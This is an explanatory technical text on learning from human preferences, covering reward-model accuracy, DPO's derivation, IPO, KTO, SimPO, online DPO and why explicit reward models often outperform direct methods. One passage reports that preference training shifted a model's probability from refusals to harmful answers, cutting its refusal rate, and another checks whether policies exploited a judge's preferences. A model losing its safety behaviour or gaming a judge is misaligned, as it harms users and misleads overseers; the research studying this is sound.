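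No reward model can always predict the choices of people who disagree with one another. The best it can do is pick the more popular answer in every pair, and it will still be wrong about the minority's choices.

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even a perfect model could predict a labeller's choice only about 73% to 84% of the time, depending on how the disagreement was spread across pairs. The limit would be 84% if opinion on every pair split 84% to 16%, and 73% if everyone agreed on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. In both cases, two random labellers would agree 73% of the time. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose comparisons they were trained on 72% of the time, so their accuracy could have risen by at most about 1 to 12 points.

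Agreement between labellers varies by project. Labellers who had produced none of InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 77% of the time. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one person's choice and the majority choice of three others, counting half an agreement when only one side called a tie. A reward model can score higher when the test labels are majority choices, which are less noisy than one person's, or when the test uses pairs with a clear right answer. This is partly why reward models can score above 90 on RewardBench.

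Developers can raise agreement between annotators by removing difficult pairs. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa rose from 0.49 for the raw preferences to 0.88 after they removed outlying judgements, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, and dropped pairs with wide disagreement or no overall preference. The remaining labels are more reliable, but they include fewer close calls for the model to learn from.

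Llama 2's helpfulness reward model predicted annotators' choices more accurately when they saw a larger difference between the two answers. On the team's helpfulness test, it was right 80.7% of the time when annotators had rated their chosen answer significantly better, 67.5% for better, 60.9% for slightly better and 54.7% for negligibly better or unsure, which is not far above guessing. The annotators also agreed with one another more often when the answers were clearly different. The developers considered accuracy on those pairs the most important for improving the chat model.

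A reward model with low accuracy may still be able to improve. The helpfulness model averaged only 63.2% on that test, but accuracy was still rising as the team added data and used larger models. Oprea and Bâra trained ten models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, and none reached 0.74 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. They then also gave the models each answer's length and toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the prompt. The best score rose to 0.84, even though the labels were just as noisy.

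## Can a language model be trained on comparisons without a separate reward model?

The Bradley–Terry loss needs a score for each answer, but this score can be calculated without a second network. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) calculate it from the policy's probabilities. Their method, DPO, needs only the preference pairs, the policy and a frozen copy of the reference model. It works out which reward a given policy would be best for, reversing RLHF's search for the best policy under a given reward.

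### From a policy back to a reward

The derivation begins with the policy that maximises the usual objective, reward minus a KL penalty weighted by β. For a prompt x, it is:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To check that no other policy does better, solve this formula for r and put the result into the objective. For any policy π, the objective then equals:

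β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π = π\*.

Unfortunately, nobody can add up Z(x) in practice. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion answers of just two tokens. That makes the formula hard to use directly, and RLHF uses reinforcement learning to approach π\* instead. Solving for the reward, though, puts Z(x) in a term of its own:

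r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first part measures how much more likely the best policy makes the answer than the reference model did. The second part depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between two rewards, and both answers in a pair share a prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. Replacing π\* with the policy being trained turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the policy:

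loss = −log σ( β log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − β log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) )

Running the policy and the reference model over the two answers gives every number in this formula.

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is an implicit reward, and it is general enough to replace an explicit one. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that any reward function can be written in this form after subtracting a suitable constant for each prompt. The subtraction changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

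### A worked example

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so both implicit rewards are 0. The predicted probability that a labeller prefers the chosen answer is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69.

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 nats and lowered the rejected answer's by 1. The chosen answer is now 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected one is about a third as likely. Their implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3. The predicted preference is σ(0.3), or 0.57, and the loss has fallen to 0.55.

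Because β is small, the predicted preference has barely moved from even, although the odds between the two answers have changed by a factor of 20.

Each update pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, which widens the gap between them but doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer becomes more likely. Both pushes have a strength of β times the probability that the model gives to the wrong choice, or 0.1 × 0.43 in this example. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly with high confidence therefore have little effect, as in reward-model training. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

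### What DPO saves and what it gives up

DPO needs no reward model, no sampling of answers during training and much less tuning than reinforcement learning. A training run is much like supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset. The reference model doesn't change, so developers can calculate its log-probabilities once, before training starts.

The algebra shows that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy, but only under certain conditions. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, state them: the Bradley–Terry model has to fit the preferences perfectly, and the reward model has to reach the optimum of its own loss. (Whether the two methods do equally well with real data is a separate matter.)

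The data also have to cover the answers that matter, but a typical dataset has only two answers per prompt. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) analyses a single training step, in which DPO makes an answer more likely when its true chance of winning is higher than the chance implied by the current policy, and less likely when it is lower. An answer that never appears in the data gets no preference signal. In a real network its probability still changes, because all answers depend on the same weights, but no comparison determines whether it rises or falls.

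Offline DPO also gets no feedback on what the policy writes as it changes. If the policy starts producing a new kind of bad answer halfway through training, the fixed pairs might not include an example of it. In RLHF, the reward model would score the new answers, though perhaps inaccurately.

Rafailov and colleagues reduce the mismatch at the start of training by drawing both answers in each pair from the reference model. When they reuse a public dataset of another model's answers, they first fine-tune their own model on the chosen answers and use the result as the reference.

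### Why the chosen answer can become less likely

In the worked example, the log-probability of the chosen answer rose by 2 nats and that of the rejected answer fell by 1. The loss would be the same if they had fallen by 2 and 5 nats respectively, because it depends only on the difference between the two changes.

The chosen and rejected answers often both become less likely during training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, cite several earlier studies that found this, and call the fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement". *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports large drops for both answers on test pairs too.

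An explicit reward model could lower the scores of the chosen and rejected answers by the same amount without any harm. But a policy's probabilities must add up to one, so any probability these two answers lose goes to other answers. This does little harm if those other answers are paraphrases of the chosen one.

Razin and colleagues found that training can also shift probability from the preferred answer to answers with the opposite meaning. They trained models on one prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as lowercase "yes"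 gained probability instead.

Their explanation is based on how a language model uses its final list of numbers to choose a token. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list, and the model scores each token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. DPO moves the model's list in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list.

In an invented example, each answer has a list of two numbers, the first for disagreement and the second for mildness. "No", the chosen answer, is (1, 1), "Never", the rejected one, is (2, 0), and "Yes" is (−2, 1). Training moves the model in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, 1). A step in that direction lowers the score of "Never" by 2, leaves "No" unchanged and raises "Yes" by 3. "Yes" gains because "Never" has a higher disagreement number than "No", so the subtraction gives a direction that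 favors agreement. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but the more alike the two answers are, the more probability the chosen one tends to lose.

This can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had shifted probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. They then compared the model's internal representations of the two answers in each pair and removed the pairs whose answers were most similar. This prevented the fall, and it worked better than adding an ordinary fine-tuning term to keep the preferred answers likely.

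### IPO and preferences that look certain

Most pairs of answers have only one label. If 80% of people would prefer answer A, a single labeller will probably choose A, and the dataset then contains no sign that anyone would choose B. The policy that best fits these data therefore gives B a probability of zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this is true whatever the value of β, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model stops working.

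The same labels would push an explicit reward model towards infinite scores, but in practice it underfits and its scores stay finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting helps keep an RLHF policy near the reference model, and that DPO loses this protection by dropping the reward model.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), changes the goal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, maximising reward means maximising the log-odds of winning. On that scale, going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of winning counts almost six times as much as going from 50% to 60%. IPO maximises the chance of winning itself, again with a KL penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the resulting loss for one pair:

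loss = ( log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) − 1/(2τ) )²

Here τ is the weight on the KL penalty. If τ is 0.1, the target gap is 5 nats. The pair in the worked example has a gap of 3 nats, so IPO would widen it. If the gap were 8 nats, IPO would narrow it, whereas DPO would keep widening it.

The evidence in the original IPO paper comes from small problems with a handful of options, not from language models. Setting a target for the gap between two answers also doesn't stop both answers' probabilities from falling together, and Razin and colleagues saw this displacement with IPO.

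### KTO and feedback without pairs

Chatbot users rarely compare two answers, but they may press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains on this kind of label. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

Like DPO, KTO uses the log of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. DPO then subtracts the log ratio of a second answer. KTO has no second answer, so it subtracts z, an estimate of how far the whole policy has moved from the reference model. Training maximises σ(β(log ratio − z)) for good answers and σ(β(z − log ratio)) for bad ones. If the policy makes good answers more likely by some crude change to everything it writes, z rises too, and the value of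 those answers does not improve. Estimating z properly would require sampling, which is slow, so KTO estimates it by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch.

Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into separate good and bad examples and used them to train models of 1 to 30 billion parameters with KTO. KTO did as well as DPO or better, even without information about which answers had been paired. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one model scored 53.5 after KTO and 40.0 after DPO on the same data. With another model, KTO still beat DPO after they discarded up to 90% of the good examples and gave the remaining ones more weight.

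Label noise may explain part of this. An example that strongly contradicts the model has almost no influence on training in KTO, but close to the maximum in DPO. This helps KTO when the label is wrong, but KTO can also fail to learn from correctly labeled examples that are difficult. Ethayarajh and colleagues do not claim that one loss is best in every setting.

### SimPO and the length of answers

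DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Every token's log-probability is negative, so a longer answer usually has a lower total. For example, an answer of 10 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each totals −6.9, while one of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.6 each totals −10.2, even though each of its tokens is more likely.

According to *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), SimPO uses the average log-probability per token as the reward and drops the reference model. The second answer then scores higher, at −0.51 against −0.69. Training without a reference model needs less memory and computation, but the loss no longer measures how far the policy has drifted.

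Some developers adopt the averaging but keep the reference model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a DPO stage of this kind with a β of 25. For an answer of 250 tokens, this is equivalent to the β of 0.1 in the worked example, because the average change per token is 250 times smaller than the total.

### Online DPO

Online DPO deals with the lack of feedback by collecting new pairs throughout training. *Apertus 1.5* describes each step for its 8-billion-parameter model. The current policy writes 12 answers to each of 256 prompts. A separate language model scores every answer for helpfulness, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt become the chosen and rejected answers in a pair. The policy then takes one step on the DPO loss, and the updated policy writes the next batch of answers.

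Over 948 steps, the judge scored about 2.9 million answers and took up 8 of the run's 24 machines. So online DPO brings back both the sampling and the second model, but still avoids the reinforcement learning algorithm.

The Apertus team tried offline and online DPO from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit, the score was 80.2 before preference training, 80.0 after offline DPO and 86.1 after online DPO. On Multi-IF, which uses multi-turn conversations, the three scores were 74.0, 77.2 and 81.4. Fresh feedback is probably not the only reason for the difference. The offline answers came from 24 other models and a different judge scored them, whereas the model being trained wrote all the answers in the online pairs.

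In *WildReward* (2026), the offline pairs also came from the policy being trained, and the same reward models labelled the online and offline data. The paper reports significant gains from online DPO and recommends it for testing reward models, though online DPO also had eight answers per prompt to choose from, compared with four for offline DPO.

Online training isn't always the safer option. When the Apertus team used it alone on their 70-billion-parameter model, the answers became short and brittle. They got better results by running offline DPO first.

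Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Ministral 3*, use a different kind of judge to train a family of small Mistral models. The policy generates two answers, and a reward model that reads both together estimates the probability that each is better. The training loss uses that probability instead of a win-or-lose label. If the reward model gives one answer an 80% chance of being better, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.4, so training doesn't widen the margin indefinitely. IPO was designed to address the same problem.

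The Ministral team also automatically treated any answer stuck in an endless loop as the loser. A fixed dataset written by other models might never include such a loop. In the team's experience, online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than offline DPO.

### Where developers use direct methods

In 2025 and 2026, many developers who publish their training recipes used DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open reasoning model trained this way. For each prompt, the chosen answer came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. The team assumed that the larger model's answer would be better, so nobody compared the two.

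Further fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the chosen answers alone lowered its average on a set of benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, probably because it had already trained on better material. Using DPO on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers instead raised the average to 72.9. In a separate test, with one evaluation run for each model, reinforcement learning brought the fine-tuned model to 71.9 and the DPO model to 74.1.

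DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning, but a run can still go wrong for reasons unrelated to preferences. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on pairs made in the same way, and the first attempt made the model less accurate. Instella sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks, and a mechanism for spreading the work evenly among them was too strong for DPO's small updates. It changed the top subnetwork for 54% of tokens. With the mechanism switched off, the top subnetwork changed for 5% of tokens, and DPO improved the model's helpfulness without harming its reasoning.

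*Limite 1B* (2026) also places DPO before reinforcement learning, and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) places it straight after supervised fine-tuning. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model for legal and other professional work that was trained with DPO at two points. The developers first used DPO to move the values of someone else's finished chat model towards a publicly written constitution. After adding specialist knowledge, they ran two more DPO stages, one on general preferences and one on tasks with tools, to prepare the model for reinforcement learning.

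Other teams used direct methods at or near the end of training. Apertus and the reasoning versions of Ministral were trained with reinforcement learning, then online DPO. Reasoning models often do worse in ordinary conversation, but online DPO substantially improved the two larger Ministral models on chat benchmarks. The smallest improved only in Mistral's own human evaluations. The average answer from the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model grew from 253 tokens after reinforcement learning to 495 after online DPO, and the model's score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval rose from 25.9 to 59.4.

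DPO is also available as a hosted service. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used OpenAI's interface to train GPT-4.1 mini on 438 preference pairs per pass, with β set manually.

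## If the data are the same, what does a separate reward model add?

DPO and RLHF can learn from the same preference pairs, but RLHF first uses them to train a reward model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that this extra step shouldn't help. By the data processing inequality, a result in information theory, processing data can lose information but cannot add any. The policy writes many new answers during RLHF, but no person judges them, so they add no information about what people prefer.

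In practice, training a separate reward model often helps. In tests by Swamy and colleagues, the policy trained with a reward model beat the one trained directly on the preference data by 10 to 12 percentage points.

### Two routes to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, fitting a reward model to the preference pairs and then finding its best policy gives the same result as fitting the policy to the pairs directly, however many pairs there are and whichever answers they cover. Every policy implies a reward for each answer, and DPO relies on this. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent all the rewards that the available policies imply and no others, and that training finds the true optimum at each stage. A version that includes a reference model also assumes that the policy network can represent the best policy.

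This works because the best fit to the data doesn't depend on how a model is written down. If a coin lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses, one person might estimate the probability of heads as 0.7 and another the log-odds as 0.85, but the two estimates are equivalent. A reward model and a policy are likewise two ways of describing the same preferences.

The usual arguments for online training don't resolve the puzzle either. A robot that practises can see its own mistakes and learn to recover from them, but a language model normally can't delete a token it has already written. A video game also gives the player real scores, whereas a reward model's scores are predictions based on the comparisons already collected.

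### The gap in practice

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) compared policies trained online and offline on four public datasets with the IPO loss. In the online runs, a preference model trained on the same dataset picked the winners among the policy's answers. At a given KL divergence from the reference model, the online policies generally had higher win rates. Their best win rates were also higher on all four datasets, although the difference was small on two. The gap remained with larger policies.

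Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online training while keeping everything else as similar as they could. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4o to judge the summaries. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy and was trained on the same preference pairs. For the online runs, they sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy and paired the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. They then used DPO instead of reinforcement learning to train on these new pairs, with the same settings as in the offline runs, so that only the training pairs differed.

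Online training did clearly better, even with the same number of training steps. It also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human judgements. To check that the policies were not just exploiting GPT-4o's preferences, the team calculated how well each one met the training objective, and online training did better on that measure too. The gap of 10 to 12 points stayed roughly the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the data.

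### Five explanations that fall short

Feedback may be more useful on answers the policy is likely to write. Tang and colleagues favoured this explanation after testing several others. Offline training improved when they generated its data with a model close to the starting policy, but not reliably when they only made the data more varied or of higher quality. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how the new answers help, since the labels for those answers come from a reward model trained on the old ones. In principle, one could calculate the best policy for a reward model without sampling from the policy.

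More recent evidence still suggests that the source of the answers matters. In *CroCo* (2026), training the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM with DPO on its own answers improved it in 10 of 14 settings. With answers from aya, a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero. Poor data probably doesn't explain the difference, because aya improved in 11 of 14 settings when trained on its own answers.

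*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that a method that samples only from the starting policy can need exponentially more data than online training, which collects people's preferences on the model's own answers as it improves. But those preferences are new information, so this result doesn't explain why a reward model helps when no new preferences are collected.

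Another explanation is that offline methods fail to keep the policy close to the reference model because they get no feedback on the policy's new answers. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but earlier work had found that adding a direct KL penalty to DPO doesn't fully close the gap with online methods. Online methods also do better on some tasks where staying close to the reference model helps little. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, online and offline training used the same form of penalty.

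Online training might also make the optimisation easier, even if the extra answers are redundant. Filling in a few more squares of a sudoku makes it quicker to solve, although the original clues already determine the solution. If redundant answers help in this way, more of them should help more. But the win rate barely changed when the team nearly tripled the online training set by adding posts from the supervised fine-tuning data, with the reward model supplying the labels.

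Reward models may make better use of varied data. The human comparisons covered summaries from many different policies, so Swamy and colleagues tested this explanation on a narrower dataset, in which the fine-tuned model wrote every summary and GPT-4o picked the winners. With this dataset, online training from the fine-tuned model did only about as well as offline DPO. However, further online training still improved the offline DPO policy, which this explanation doesn't predict.

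The remaining possibility is that explicit reward models are better at judging unfamiliar answers. The team compared an explicit reward model with two implicit ones, one with a reference model and one without. The explicit model predicted held-out human preferences best, and the implicit model with a reference model did worst. The three models ranked in the same order in best-of-n sampling as the number of candidate summaries grew. So the explicit model was already better on familiar answers, which needs a separate explanation.

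### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose that the advantage comes from a generation–verification gap, meaning that it is harder to produce a good answer than to recognise one. For example, checking a route through a maze only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing the route requires knowing which way to turn at every junction.

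A policy has a similar problem. It chooses one token at a time, so its score for each possible next token has to reflect how good the finished answer could turn out to be. With the penalty weight β set to 1 and no reference model, the ideal score is:

Q(text so far, next token) = log Σ e^(r(finished answer))

The sum covers every answer that begins with the text so far and that token. A reward model only has to learn r, the reward for a finished answer. DPO also scores finished answers, but it builds each score from the policy's token probabilities, so it has to learn Q. Computing a policy's implied reward takes only a logarithm, but finding the best policy for a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

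This alone doesn't explain why the reward model would need less data, since both networks are the same size and can represent equally complicated functions. Swamy and colleagues also assume that large neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. If good summaries follow fairly simple rules, the reward model can learn them from a limited number of pairs. Reinforcement learning then only needs to consider policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the pairs but aren't best for any simple reward.

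The reward model adds a preference for simple explanations of the data, but no new information. The team proves that DPO would find the same policy as RLHF if it could search only among policies that are optimal for simple reward functions. They know of no practical way to restrict the search this way except by training a reward model first.

In best-of-n sampling, a reward model much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This is one sign that judging summaries is simple.

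The explanation also predicts that online training should lose its advantage on tasks where writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They cut the summaries to two words, so the policy had almost nothing to plan. GPT-4o supplied the comparisons. Adding online training to offline DPO raised the win rate by only about 1 point.
- They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. A judge would have to know the reference summary to apply this score exactly, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it. Online training brought no improvement. A second pass of offline DPO did raise the score slightly, so the policy had not reached the maximum.

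These are the strongest results in the paper, because they could easily have contradicted the hypothesis. But the hypothesis also predicts that the gap will disappear once there are enough pairs to determine the policy fully, and the gap showed no sign of narrowing as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues suggest that summarisation would need far more data than they had, which may be true but leaves this prediction untested.

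Research on learning from demonstrations supports a similar conclusion. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a robotics paper, cites a theorem by Setlur and colleagues that compares learning a judge with imitating experts who solve problems in different ways. With n examples, the shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/n for the judge and 1/√n for imitation, so a hundred times as much data would cut it by a factor of 100 with a judge but only 10 with imitation.

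A judge much smaller than the policy was good enough for summaries, but a small judge may not be enough for harder tasks. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to judge its own mathematical answers. Using this trained judge as the reward model improved the policy no more than prompting the original model to judge. The paper concludes that the judge has to be more capable than the policy.

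Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a larger advantage on tasks that require long planning, as AI agents' tasks often do. But online training is expensive for such tasks, so *OffSeeker* (2026) trains research agents with offline DPO instead, using about 21,000 pairs of recorded attempts.

### Judging without being able to write

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model trained with DPO can score answers accurately even if it can't write good ones. This is evidence against the explanation that DPO scores answers less accurately because the model also has to learn to write them.

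An implicit reward depends on how much training has changed an answer's probability, not on the probability itself. Suppose β is 0.1 and correct answers need to score 1 point higher than incorrect ones. Razin and colleagues prove that the total probability of correct answers need not rise by more than a factor of e^(1/0.1), or about 22,000. If the reference model gives correct answers a total probability of 10⁻³⁰, the trained policy can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one while giving the correct ones a total probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁶, so in practice it would never write a correct answer.

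They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. Each prompt described a network with at least one such route, and each preference pair contained a correct route and an incorrect one. Both reward models were trained from the same 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The implicit one picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, and the explicit one in 98.0%. When the implicit model had to write routes itself, it produced no correct ones, even for the networks in its training data.

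Tang and colleagues had seen a milder version of this in ordinary text. Their offline policies were better than their online ones at picking the preferred answer in a pair, but wrote worse answers.

### Relying on particular words

Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference in accuracy to how each type of reward model generalises from one answer to another. They work out how a single training step changes the reward for an answer that isn't in the training data.

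Suppose the chosen answer is "Yes" and the rejected answer is "No". An explicit reward model represents each answer as a list of numbers, and the training step moves its weights in the direction of the list for "Yes" minus the list for "No". This raises the reward for any other answer whose list is more like the one for "Yes" than the one for "No". Language models tend to represent similar meanings with similar lists, so the reward for "Sure" should rise and the reward for "Nope" should fall, even if neither word appeared in training.

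An implicit reward model gets its reward from the probabilities of particular tokens. The same training step raises the network's score for the token "Yes" and lowers its score for "No", but leaves the scores for "Sure" and "Nope" alone. The probabilities must add up to one, so if "Yes" starts at 0.5 and "No" at 0.2, adding 0.1 to the score for "Yes" and subtracting 0.1 from the score for "No" makes both "Sure" and "Nope" about 3% less likely. Their implicit rewards fall by the same amount, so the model still doesn't rank one above the other. Razin and colleagues prove that this remains true however long training lasts, provided that answers are one token long and training doesn't change the lists.

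With longer answers, an implicit reward model can do worse than chance. Training moves probability towards the chosen answer's exact words and away from the alternatives at each point in a sentence. A paraphrase of the chosen answer tends to reach similar points but use different words, so its reward can fall. A paraphrase of the rejected answer can gain reward because training moves probability away from the rejected answer's exact words and towards the alternatives.

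To test this, the team asked models whether they agreed with various statements. They wrote four answers that agreed, always the chosen ones, and four that disagreed. Both types of reward model learned to rank these perfectly. On paraphrases of the same answers, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. The implicit models had learned to prefer certain sentences, which reversed their preference when the wording changed.

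Ordinary data produced smaller differences. The team trained both types from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using either general chat data from UltraFeedback or mathematical answers from RewardMATH. These are the average accuracies:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat | The same chat answers, paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
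| Chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The explicit models did better when the wording changed but the subject didn't. They also did better on new chat answers, which Razin and colleagues think is because those answers express familiar content in different words. The implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed. But both types were close to guessing in the last row, so the evidence for the implicit models' advantage comes from the move from chat to mathematics and code. Reliance on particular words does not explain that result, and the team leaves its cause an open question.

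They also ruled out two other causes of the accuracy gap. The gap remained when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward, and also when they trained explicit models on the lists for every token instead of only the last token.

### How far the two accounts conflict

Swamy and colleagues use the generation–verification gap to explain both why RLHF produces better policies and why explicit reward models are more accurate. Razin and colleagues dispute only the second explanation. They accept that the gap may help explain why RLHF produces better policies, and suggest that DPO's reliance on particular words could be another cause.

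Their theorem also doesn't settle how much data each type of model needs. It shows that an implicit reward model can judge well without writing well, and the experiment with routes shows that training can find such a model. Swamy and colleagues make a claim about efficiency, which is that a limited number of pairs determines a good judge sooner than a good writer. The implicit model that recognised nearly every correct route and wrote none is quite compatible with that. (An explicit reward model might not have helped the policy either, because reinforcement learning needs it to produce a correct route occasionally.)

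Both explanations also fit the two tests in which the advantage of online training disappeared. One test used two-word summaries, which can be reworded in fewer ways, so relying on particular words should do less harm. The other used ROUGE-L, which gives higher scores for matching words, so relying on particular words is close to what the task requires. A better test would use long answers that are as hard to judge as to write and whose quality doesn't depend on their wording.

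### When each method wins

The proof that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy assumes that the reward model and the policy have matching capabilities. In practice they may have very different ones, as with InstructGPT's largest policy and its much smaller reward model. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which method wins when one or both networks are too limited. They first assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation:

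| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win, but they tie if their limits match |

A poor reward model harms RLHF because the policy is then optimised for the wrong target. DPO avoids this error by fitting the policy to the preferences directly. When the reward model is accurate but the policy is limited, RLHF can still search for the best available policy. DPO searches for the policy whose implied rewards best match the comparisons, which may be a different policy.

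Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three answers, A, B and C. Their true rewards are equivalent to 1, 2 and 0, so B is the best. The policy starts with equal probabilities and has only one adjustable number, θ. It gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so making A more likely always makes B less likely.

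Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, and β is 1. People prefer A, and DPO can match how often they choose it by setting θ to about 1. The probabilities of A, B and C become 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. B, the best answer, is now the least likely, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.85. RLHF with the correct rewards would instead set θ to about −1, which gives B a probability of 0.67 and raises the average reward to 1.42.

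More data of the same kind wouldn't help DPO, because the example already allows unlimited comparisons. If most of those comparisons had been between A and B, DPO would have moved in the right direction. So when the policy is limited, the result can depend on which pairs the developers collected. An explicit reward model with enough capacity would learn all three rewards from either dataset, as long as the dataset included enough of each comparison.

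Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which gives each training answer an extra adjustable number to account for the part of the answer's reward that the policy can't represent. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. This suggests that some of DPO's weakness can be fixed without a separate reward model.

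Collecting new preferences on the policy's own answers may not be enough. Shi and colleagues construct a case where online DPO does no better than offline DPO because the policy is too limited, even with a carefully designed method for choosing answers. But when the policy and the reward model are limited in the same way, online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO. This theory takes the labels for online DPO from the true preferences, whereas Swamy and colleagues' experiments took them from the reward model.

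With limited data, RLHF can outperform DPO even if both networks have enough capacity. Shi and colleagues analyse two-token answers described by d features, of which only k affect the reward through the first token. Because most features don't matter, a reward model's error can shrink roughly in proportion to (k log d)/n, where n is the number of pairs. With DPO, the policy's first token also has to reflect what is likely to come next, which can make every feature matter, so the error shrinks only in proportion to d/n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, k log d is about 345, so DPO would need roughly three times as many pairs, ignoring constant factors. The method that achieves the faster rate is hard to compute, and a more practical one has a weaker guarantee.

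They tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers and used the true reward, RLHF beat online DPO. When they trained the whole policy but used a weak reward model, online DPO did better. They also trained explicit and implicit reward models on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, and the explicit ones did better when data was scarce.

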